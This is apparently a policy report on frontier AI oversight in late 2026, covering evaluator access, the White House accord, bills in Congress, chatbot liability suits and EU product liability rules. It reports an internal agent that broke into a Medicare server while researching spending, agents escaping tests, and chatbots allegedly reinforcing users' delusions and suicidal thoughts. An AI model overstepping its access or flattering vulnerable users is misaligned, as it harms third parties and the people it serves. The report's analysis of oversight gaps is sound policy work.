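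The evaluators' announced role at both companies is to investigate and report, not to stop a training run. Data monitoring committees in medicine also only advise, but the review boards and the FDA above them can stop the trial. A bank supervisor can also use a government's powers, whereas an AI company can end its evaluators' access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development.

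OpenAI's assessors had little time to produce findings by early December. Transluce announced a six-week assessment on 13 November and would not finish until 25 December even if it began that day. Apollo's four-month assessment cannot end before the middle of March 2027.

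## The White House accord and the bills before Congress, September to December 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, less than three weeks after Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators into their companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the six executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

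Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would both check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

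Because the promises cover training, they would apply to accidents like the Hugging Face attack. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose both. The auditor also assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as planned would pass, as it would under the Illinois audits.

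Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name members or explain how it would work. The accord gives nobody the power to inspect a company or stop a model, so anyone overseeing it would have to rely on persuasion or other laws. The most visible steps since the signing are the outside assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had promised these before they signed, and OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, so little of this is due to the accord.

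### The main bills and drafts

The accord states that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. Congress had not done so by 4 December, when the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas a final law might contain.

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model by its release and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would also need a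 registration, a safety framework and a yearly outside audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to their records at any time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

The verification organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $50 billion (0.01 × $5 trillion), so the model would pass, although a regulator more worried about the worst case might well refuse it. The result also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which Carpenter pointed out in 2024 that nobody could then estimate reliably.

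Under the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. A weaker provision would let Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could lower it as algorithms improve.

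The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and what the developer must do to end it. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

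The standard for these orders, "imminent catastrophic risk", is lower than it sounds. The bill defines it as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the same casualty and damage limits as in SB 53. A Secretary could therefore argue that the risk is present today even if the disaster might be years away. Courts would probably have to decide whether Congress meant that.

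Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she published an outline of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and by 29 November Trahan had not released the full text.

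The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is narrower. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

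Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress but had not made it public by early November. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic's June policy proposal sounded tougher because it would have let the government block models that failed their tests. The company has an obvious interest in making Commerce go to court, since it lost two and a half weeks of sales because of a letter from the Commerce Secretary.

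OpenAI's plan, also from June, would require evaluation by CAISI before release but would not let CAISI block a release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

The American AI Security Act goes further. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. It would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law set a similar deadline, but the FDA could restart it by asking for more data, whereas the NSA would get only one extension.

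Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Current models arguably meet the first two, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how many criteria a model must meet.

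The table compares the accord with these proposals, assuming that the ordinary rules for challenging the government in court apply to the Kill Switch Act, the NSA review and the ban.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Does it reach training? | Who examines | Who can stop a model, and when | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Yes, by promise | Company's own team and chosen auditor | Only the company | None |
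| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Yes, in an emergency | Private auditors; verification organisations for the top tier | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, then federal courts in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems with over $100 million of training compute and $500 million in sales the previous year | No | Homeland Security, from incident reports | Homeland Security, after an incident | Ordinary |
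| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million or spend over $1 billion a year on AI | Outside reviews, but the power to block covers release and use | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A judge, for a near-term risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Needed before any order |
| OpenAI's plan | Frontier developers, with no threshold set | No | CAISI | Nobody | None needed |
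| American AI Security Act | Models that Commerce would define | Only through records | NSA | NSA, until its deadline | Ordinary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced AI | Yes | A future agency | Congress, by banning it in advance | Ordinary |

### A model found dangerous a week before release

Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the first section belongs to one of the five largest developers, which plans to release it next Monday. Today an outside evaluator finds that the model can break into an electricity grid's control systems without human help. The developer thinks the evaluator is exaggerating and wants to release the model anyway.

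Under the accord, the evaluator would report to the board committee. If the committee sided with management, the company could then release the model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours, until Thursday, to alert Commerce. The Secretary would then have four days before the launch. If there was no time to give notice, he could issue a provisional order immediately. He could also forbid staff to use the model. Together, a provisional and a final order could hold the model for 135 days before he needed a new finding. If he issued no order, the developer could release the model.

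Anthropic's draft sets the same 72-hour deadline, but Commerce would have to find a judge and prove its case within that time. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so meeting the deadline is feasible if the evidence is ready. It would be much harder if the evaluator's only evidence was a test that the developer disputed. The order also might not stop internal use, depending on how the final text defines "use".

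The Kill Switch Act would probably have no effect that week, because a new model has no sales from the previous year and a discovery in testing is not a covered incident. Homeland Security could act only after the release, and only if the model counted as a new version of a product that already had enough sales to qualify.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could warn everybody, but the developer could ignore the warning. If the NSA was still in the first 30 days of its review, it could extend the review and recommend repairs, which the developer would generally have to make before release. The ban would already have paused development of the model, whether or not it was dangerous.

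### Who should decide

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, criticises the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe before it is released to the public. The model can be released unless the Secretary steps in. Sexton would give the decision to CAISI or to licensed verification organisations. Gottheimer doubts that private testers could replace the government, because the testers lack the staff and the security clearances.

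Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and objects to anything that might slow the industry. Sexton himself warns that a president could use control over releases for reasons unrelated to safety, and gives the Fable suspension as an example. Written reasons, expiry dates and court review would reduce that danger. The FRONTIER Act provides for all three, and would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter relied on national-security provisions of export law, and a determined Secretary might still try to use them.

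The deadlines in the OpenAI and Gottheimer plans make staffing almost as important as legal power. Suppose five developers each submit six new or modified models a year and every review takes 30 days. On average,

5 × 6 × 30/365 ≈ 2.5 reviews

would be under way at once. With 15 specialists on each, CAISI would need about 37 people, nearly all of the 44 that its current budget could pay for. If reviews took 60 days, it would need 74. Sexton's proposed budget of at least $100 million a year therefore looks reasonable, while a compulsory test on CAISI's present budget would often end with the deadline passing.

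Supporters of private verifiers think they could keep up with the industry better and would be harder for the White House to control. Their weakness is that the developers pay them. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. That gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, though they may also report every conceivable one to protect themselves. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be both faster and more independent. Building a new private industry to check so few companies does seem roundabout.

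### Overriding state law

Companies and the administration mostly want one national rule. OpenAI's plan would copy the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the group's own economist assumed. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the effects of the FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules on developers only for disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports.

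The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill much like California's SB 53, and the Utah bill then died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends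 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Opponents worry that Congress will replace working rules with weak or unfinished ones. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, told a Washington panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

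Even without a freeze, the FRONTIER Act could leave a gap in enforcement. If Congress passed the July version in March 2027, large developers would have until March 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If the act overrode state law immediately, California would lose its power to enforce safety frameworks up to a year before the federal duty began. AVERI, a research institute that supports audits, praised the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements are ready. That seems an easy improvement, since it would add nothing to the duties companies already have.

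Trahan's November outline would go further by overriding only weaker state laws, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards. Their approach would protect most of what California's experts want to add, but it may be hard to tell which law is stronger. For example, a state might require reports within 48 hours but only when somebody is hurt, while the federal law covers harmless escapes and allows more time. Companies would probably have to follow both until a court decided.

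### The election and the polls

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may have cared mainly about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

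Polls about AI itself show broad but vague support for regulation. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from earlier in the year, in which 65 per cent of respondents, and 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Neither result shows whether people want a government veto, private audits or a ban, or how much delay they would accept.

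The new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would also need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's plan for federal legislation, published in March, seeks a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Associated Press lists five of the plan's aims, including protecting children and preventing higher electricity costs, and none of the five concerns catastrophic risk.

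Some Democrats don't want to wait for the new Congress. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January. On 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

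## Liability, investigations and personal responsibility up to December 2026

People harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer under long-standing law, usually for negligence, product liability or both. Congress may take years to agree on new duties for developers.

### What an injured person must prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused an injury. Courts have no settled standard for how carefully a company should train a general-purpose model. A developer can also argue that it could not foresee what one of its millions of users would do. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT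 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Claimants can sometimes avoid arguing over whether the defendant took enough care by showing that it broke a law meant to prevent that kind of injury. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight suits against OpenAI, four of which rely on California's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide. Claimants in those four may struggle to prove that the encouragement was deliberate, because it's unclear whose intention would count when a model wrote the messages.

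Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. This helps claimants less in America, where courts often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was reasonably available, which brings back much of the argument about care.

Causation is difficult to prove in both kinds of case. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user asked, and a person usually has to act on the answer before anyone gets hurt. The company may also have replaced the model by the time of the trial. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by another drug. In CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied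 that the conversations used a version that is no longer available. Unless OpenAI kept a copy, experts can't test how that version would have answered other people.

Good statistics may not settle an individual case either. A civil claimant generally has to show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. If a product multiplies a risk by R, the chance that it caused any one injury among its users is roughly

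(R − 1)/R

so R must be above 2. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, R was about 1.8 (46 heart attacks and similar events on the drug, against 26 on placebo), so the chance that the drug caused any one of the 46 was about 43 per cent. On those figures alone, Merck could have argued that each patient would probably have fallen ill anyway. People suing over chatbots and suicide are in a weaker position, because they have no comparable trial at all.

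### American rulings so far

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. Megan Garcia sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and a federal court in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. The court was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* considers that question still open. Both are partly right, because the court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design but was deciding only whether the case could continue. The parties later settled.

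OpenAI faces the largest group of cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered 12 suits over ChatGPT to be coordinated. The plaintiffs allege a "sycophantic design", saying the chatbot was so eager to please that it reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agrees, the product claims could fail, because American product liability generally doesn't cover services. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

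OpenAI may also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. This defence is unlikely to work against claims about design, according to an article in the National Law Review, and a chatbot writes its own answers rather than posting other people's. Plaintiffs who overcome the defence could still lose on other grounds. A New York federal court dismissed claims that the gambling company DraftKings had designed its service to be addictive, because New York product liability law requires a physical injury. Someone who suffered only psychological harm from a chatbot could lose there for the same reason.

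Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and representatives of the two estates sued OpenAI in different courts. On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let both cases continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's. He did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

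A California law cited by Nelson's parents bars AI companies from defending themselves by claiming that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously. Companies might otherwise be tempted to make the same argument in a case about agents that escape from a test. Even with this law, the claimant must still prove that the agents caused the harm.

SB 813 gives audited developers limited protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. An audit under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but expects that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a company if it identified a danger that the company then ignored. Limiting the protection is sensible, since even drug companies can't rely on official approval to shield them from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over an inadequate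 warning on a label that the FDA had approved.

### Europe's revised product liability rules

The European Union has legislated in advance on some questions now before American courts. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the start a day earlier from the original "after 9 December". Under the directive, software counts as a product, including software used online, and AI developers count as manufacturers.

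Under European Union product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the law's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. Member states may remove that defence for some products.

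Suppose a man in Budapest asks a chatbot released in January 2027 about a painkiller, takes the dose it recommends and suffers liver failure. If he sues, and the conversation and his medical records make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. If the developer complies but the model is too complex for him to prove his case, he need only show that a defect probably existed and probably caused the injury, without explaining how the model works. The developer can then try to disprove the presumption.

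The developer's best argument may be that its chatbot supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though it mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The man could answer that the directive's preamble excludes the content of files such as e-books, but the chatbot's software composed this advice for him. His argument seems stronger, but a court could disagree.

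A product is also presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It is uncertain whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such rules. If they do, a Commission finding that a provider breached them could help injured people more than the fine that comes with it.

Under the directive, a developer remains liable for defects introduced by software updates under its control, and a substantially modified product counts as a new one. A chatbot already on sale could therefore come under the new rules after a large enough update.

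These rules would have done little about the summer's break-ins, even if they had applied by then. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used professionally. A data leak doesn't qualify. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed because it is a company, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not put on the market. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is also exempt, although a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable.

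Each member state must turn the directive into national law. By June 2026, only Hungary had done so and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had still not published a draft, although its government said it would meet the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone.

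A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who have to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, during a broader reconsideration of regulation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Businesses such as Hugging Face therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law. Britain is further behind on product liability. Its Law Commission proposed on 8 October to treat software as a product, but does not expect to finish its report until late 2027.

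### The Medicare breach

Victims can't sue or demand an investigation over an incident they don't know about. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

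| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
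| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of the breach | 97 |

Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server. It read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

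Nobody noticed the incident for the first 54 days, and OpenAI found it only by searching the records of billions of agent runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already had a record of the break-in. The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI then sent its warning to a public tip inbox, where it sat unread for about a day and a half. The government also made mistakes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but said the investigation would also examine why official systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

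Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the inquiry would also examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. That looks difficult because hacking offences usually require somebody to have intended the access, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend".

In early October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The Medicare portal breach has also strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. No charge or fine appears to have followed by early December.

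### Federal and state investigations

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is running the widest investigation. It began in the summer, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The agency reportedly also plans to question the companies' top executives.

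The marketing materials matter because the FTC has no AI safety law to enforce. It has power over unfair or deceptive practices, as Keith (2026) explains in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. A company deceives consumers if it says its models are safer than they are. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. An agent's attack on another company's servers doesn't fit either test neatly. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

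The states have moved faster. In October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, which are an awkward substitute for rules on training. California brought its own case over the Hugging Face attack a month later.

### Which individuals can be held responsible

The EU's code of practice asks each signatory to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as oversight (supervising the company's risk management), ownership (managing the risks directly), support and monitoring (helping and checking those who manage the risks), and assurance (confirming that the risk management works). The company must describe the arrangement in its safety framework and give the people involved enough staff, money, information and computing power. This should make it easier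 to find out who approved a dangerous training run. But the AI Act's fines fall on the company, so an executive who neglects these duties is accountable mainly to the employer.

American plaintiffs have sued executives personally. Nelson's parents and Soelberg's estate both named Sam Altman as a defendant. To win against him, they would generally have to show that he took part in the wrongdoing, not just that he ran the company.

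Drug law is much harsher. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, under a statute that also covers medicines. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended any violation, because he had the authority to prevent it. The frontier AI laws of California and New York have no equivalent rule and direct their penalties at companies.

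Employees are often the only people who know that a company is ignoring a danger. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on critical safety risks and who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. This leaves a serious gap, because an employee who told an embedded evaluator would probably have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also doesn't protect contractors or former employees, though Newsom's experts want to include them. EU whistleblower law, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects both groups.

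No US state requires a personal licence to train or release a frontier model, and neither does the EU or China. A medical board can stop a dangerous doctor from practising anywhere in its state, but an engineer dismissed for recklessness can join another AI company the next day. Licensing every engineer would be excessive, and would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which followed small misjudgements by several people. It would be more practical to license the few managers who can approve or restart a large training run. A licence would give them a personal reason to stop when the evidence is unclear. However, the fear of losing it might also tempt them to conceal a warning, so the scheme would need to punish concealment more severely than honest mistakes.

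## What is covered and what is missing in December 2026, stage by stage

Medicine has, in some form, several checks that frontier AI lacks, including a personal licence for the managers who approve training runs. The table shows where the other checks stood in early December 2026. A check is binding if a law in force requires it, voluntary if companies have only promised it, and proposed if it appears only in a bill, a draft rule or official advice. Permission to train and the release decision count as binding only if someone outside the company can refuse.

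The medicine and research columns describe American rules, and most of the research rules apply only to federally funded work. In these columns, a trial or experiment corresponds to training, and selling a drug or publishing a result corresponds to release.

| Stage | Medicine | Research | EU | US states | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | Binding: FDA can block a trial | Binding: review board must approve | Absent: notice only | Absent: New York registers companies from January | Absent: one bill would pause development | Proposed: expert review of some AI research |
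| Monitoring during training | Binding: side-effect reports | Binding: board can suspend a study | Binding: developer assesses its own risks | Proposed: outside tests in California | Voluntary: White House accord | Absent |
| Internal deployment | Binding: same rules as any trial | Binding: registration for listed pathogens | Binding, but coverage disputed | Binding: regular risk summaries | Proposed: emergency orders | Absent |
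| Release decision | Binding: FDA approval | Absent: boards don't approve publication | Absent: developer decides | Absent: developer decides | Proposed: NSA review | Binding: tests and filing |
| Monitoring after release | Binding: side-effect reports | Absent once a study ends | Binding: serious incidents | Binding: critical incidents | Voluntary: White House accord | Binding: cybersecurity incidents |
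| Recall | Binding: FDA can withdraw approval | Absent: findings stay public | Binding: Commission orders | Proposed: California shutdown order | Binding, on doubtful authority: export controls | Binding: suspension of services |
| Compensation | Binding: lawsuits | Binding: lawsuits | Binding from 9 December, where enacted: product liability | Binding: lawsuits | Absent: mostly left to state law | Binding: civil code |
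| Personal licensing | Binding: doctors | Absent, apart from security checks for listed pathogens | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Medicine has a binding check in every row. For AI, only four of the 16 cells up to and including the release decision contain a binding check, compared with nine of the 12 for post-release monitoring, recall and compensation. Three of those four early checks rely on the developer's own assessments. The fourth is China's filing system, which applies just before launch and mainly concerns content. AI law is therefore weakest before release, which is when the worst accidents of 2026 happened.

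Research oversight has the opposite weakness, because review boards have no authority over what happens to findings after publication. Open-weight models resemble published findings in this respect.

### A model trained in California

This example follows a hypothetical developer with revenue above $500 million that has signed the EU's code of practice. On 1 February 2027 it begins training the trillion-parameter model described in the first section. The run takes place in California, proceeds at a steady rate for 120 days and ends on 31 May. Staff in California then use the model to write software for three months, and on 1 September the company puts the model on sale in New York and the EU. The example assumes that no new law takes effect in the meantime.

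Developers don't have to notify any American authority before they start a training run. California keeps no register of developers. New York will keep one, but the filing covers a company's owners and contacts, not its models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

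The European Commission should hear about the run around the start of training, although the run doesn't pass 10^25 operations until its tenth day. The Commission can ask questions but has no express power to stop the run.

California's definitions leave a gap that may be accidental. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the company as a frontier developer from the first day because it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26, and this run doesn't reach that figure until its hundredth day, 11 May. If the half-trained model escaped in April, the company could argue that no frontier model was involved, so it had nothing to report. New York's act has the same wording.

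While the developer's staff use the model, California's Office of Emergency Services receives regular risk summaries. If the developer follows calendar quarters, the first summary covers only June. The second covers July and August and isn't ready until the model has been on sale for a month. The office can't order the developer to stop using the model. New York gets no information about the model unless staff there use it too. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains that federal safeguards are still voluntary. CAISI therefore sees the model only if the developer offers it.

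On 10 July an AI agent that a developer is using for internal work breaks into another company's network, and the developer notices the same day. Nobody is hurt, so the developer probably doesn't have to tell California. Under the EU's code, the developer would have until 15 July to send the AI Office a first report, if it accepts that the code covers this use and that the breach was serious. California's Attorney General could ask a court to intervene under older laws, as he has done with OpenAI, but he would first have to learn of the breach.

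An employee who works on such risks could tell him, and SB 53 would protect that employee from retaliation. The act also requires the company to give monthly updates to employees who report anonymously within the company, and to share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds no whistleblower protection in New York's act. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam.

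On 1 September the developer publishes the model report that both states require. It sends the AI Office a more detailed report that day, or by 22 September if it uses the code's extension. The Commission can now restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Neither state can take the model off sale under its frontier AI law, though the Commerce Department could try sending another export-control letter.

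This is the first day any authority has a clear power to withdraw the model, seven months after training began. Even then, the developer could keep using it in California. A drug company would have had to give the FDA 30 days to object before the first volunteer took the drug.

### Oversight of internal use

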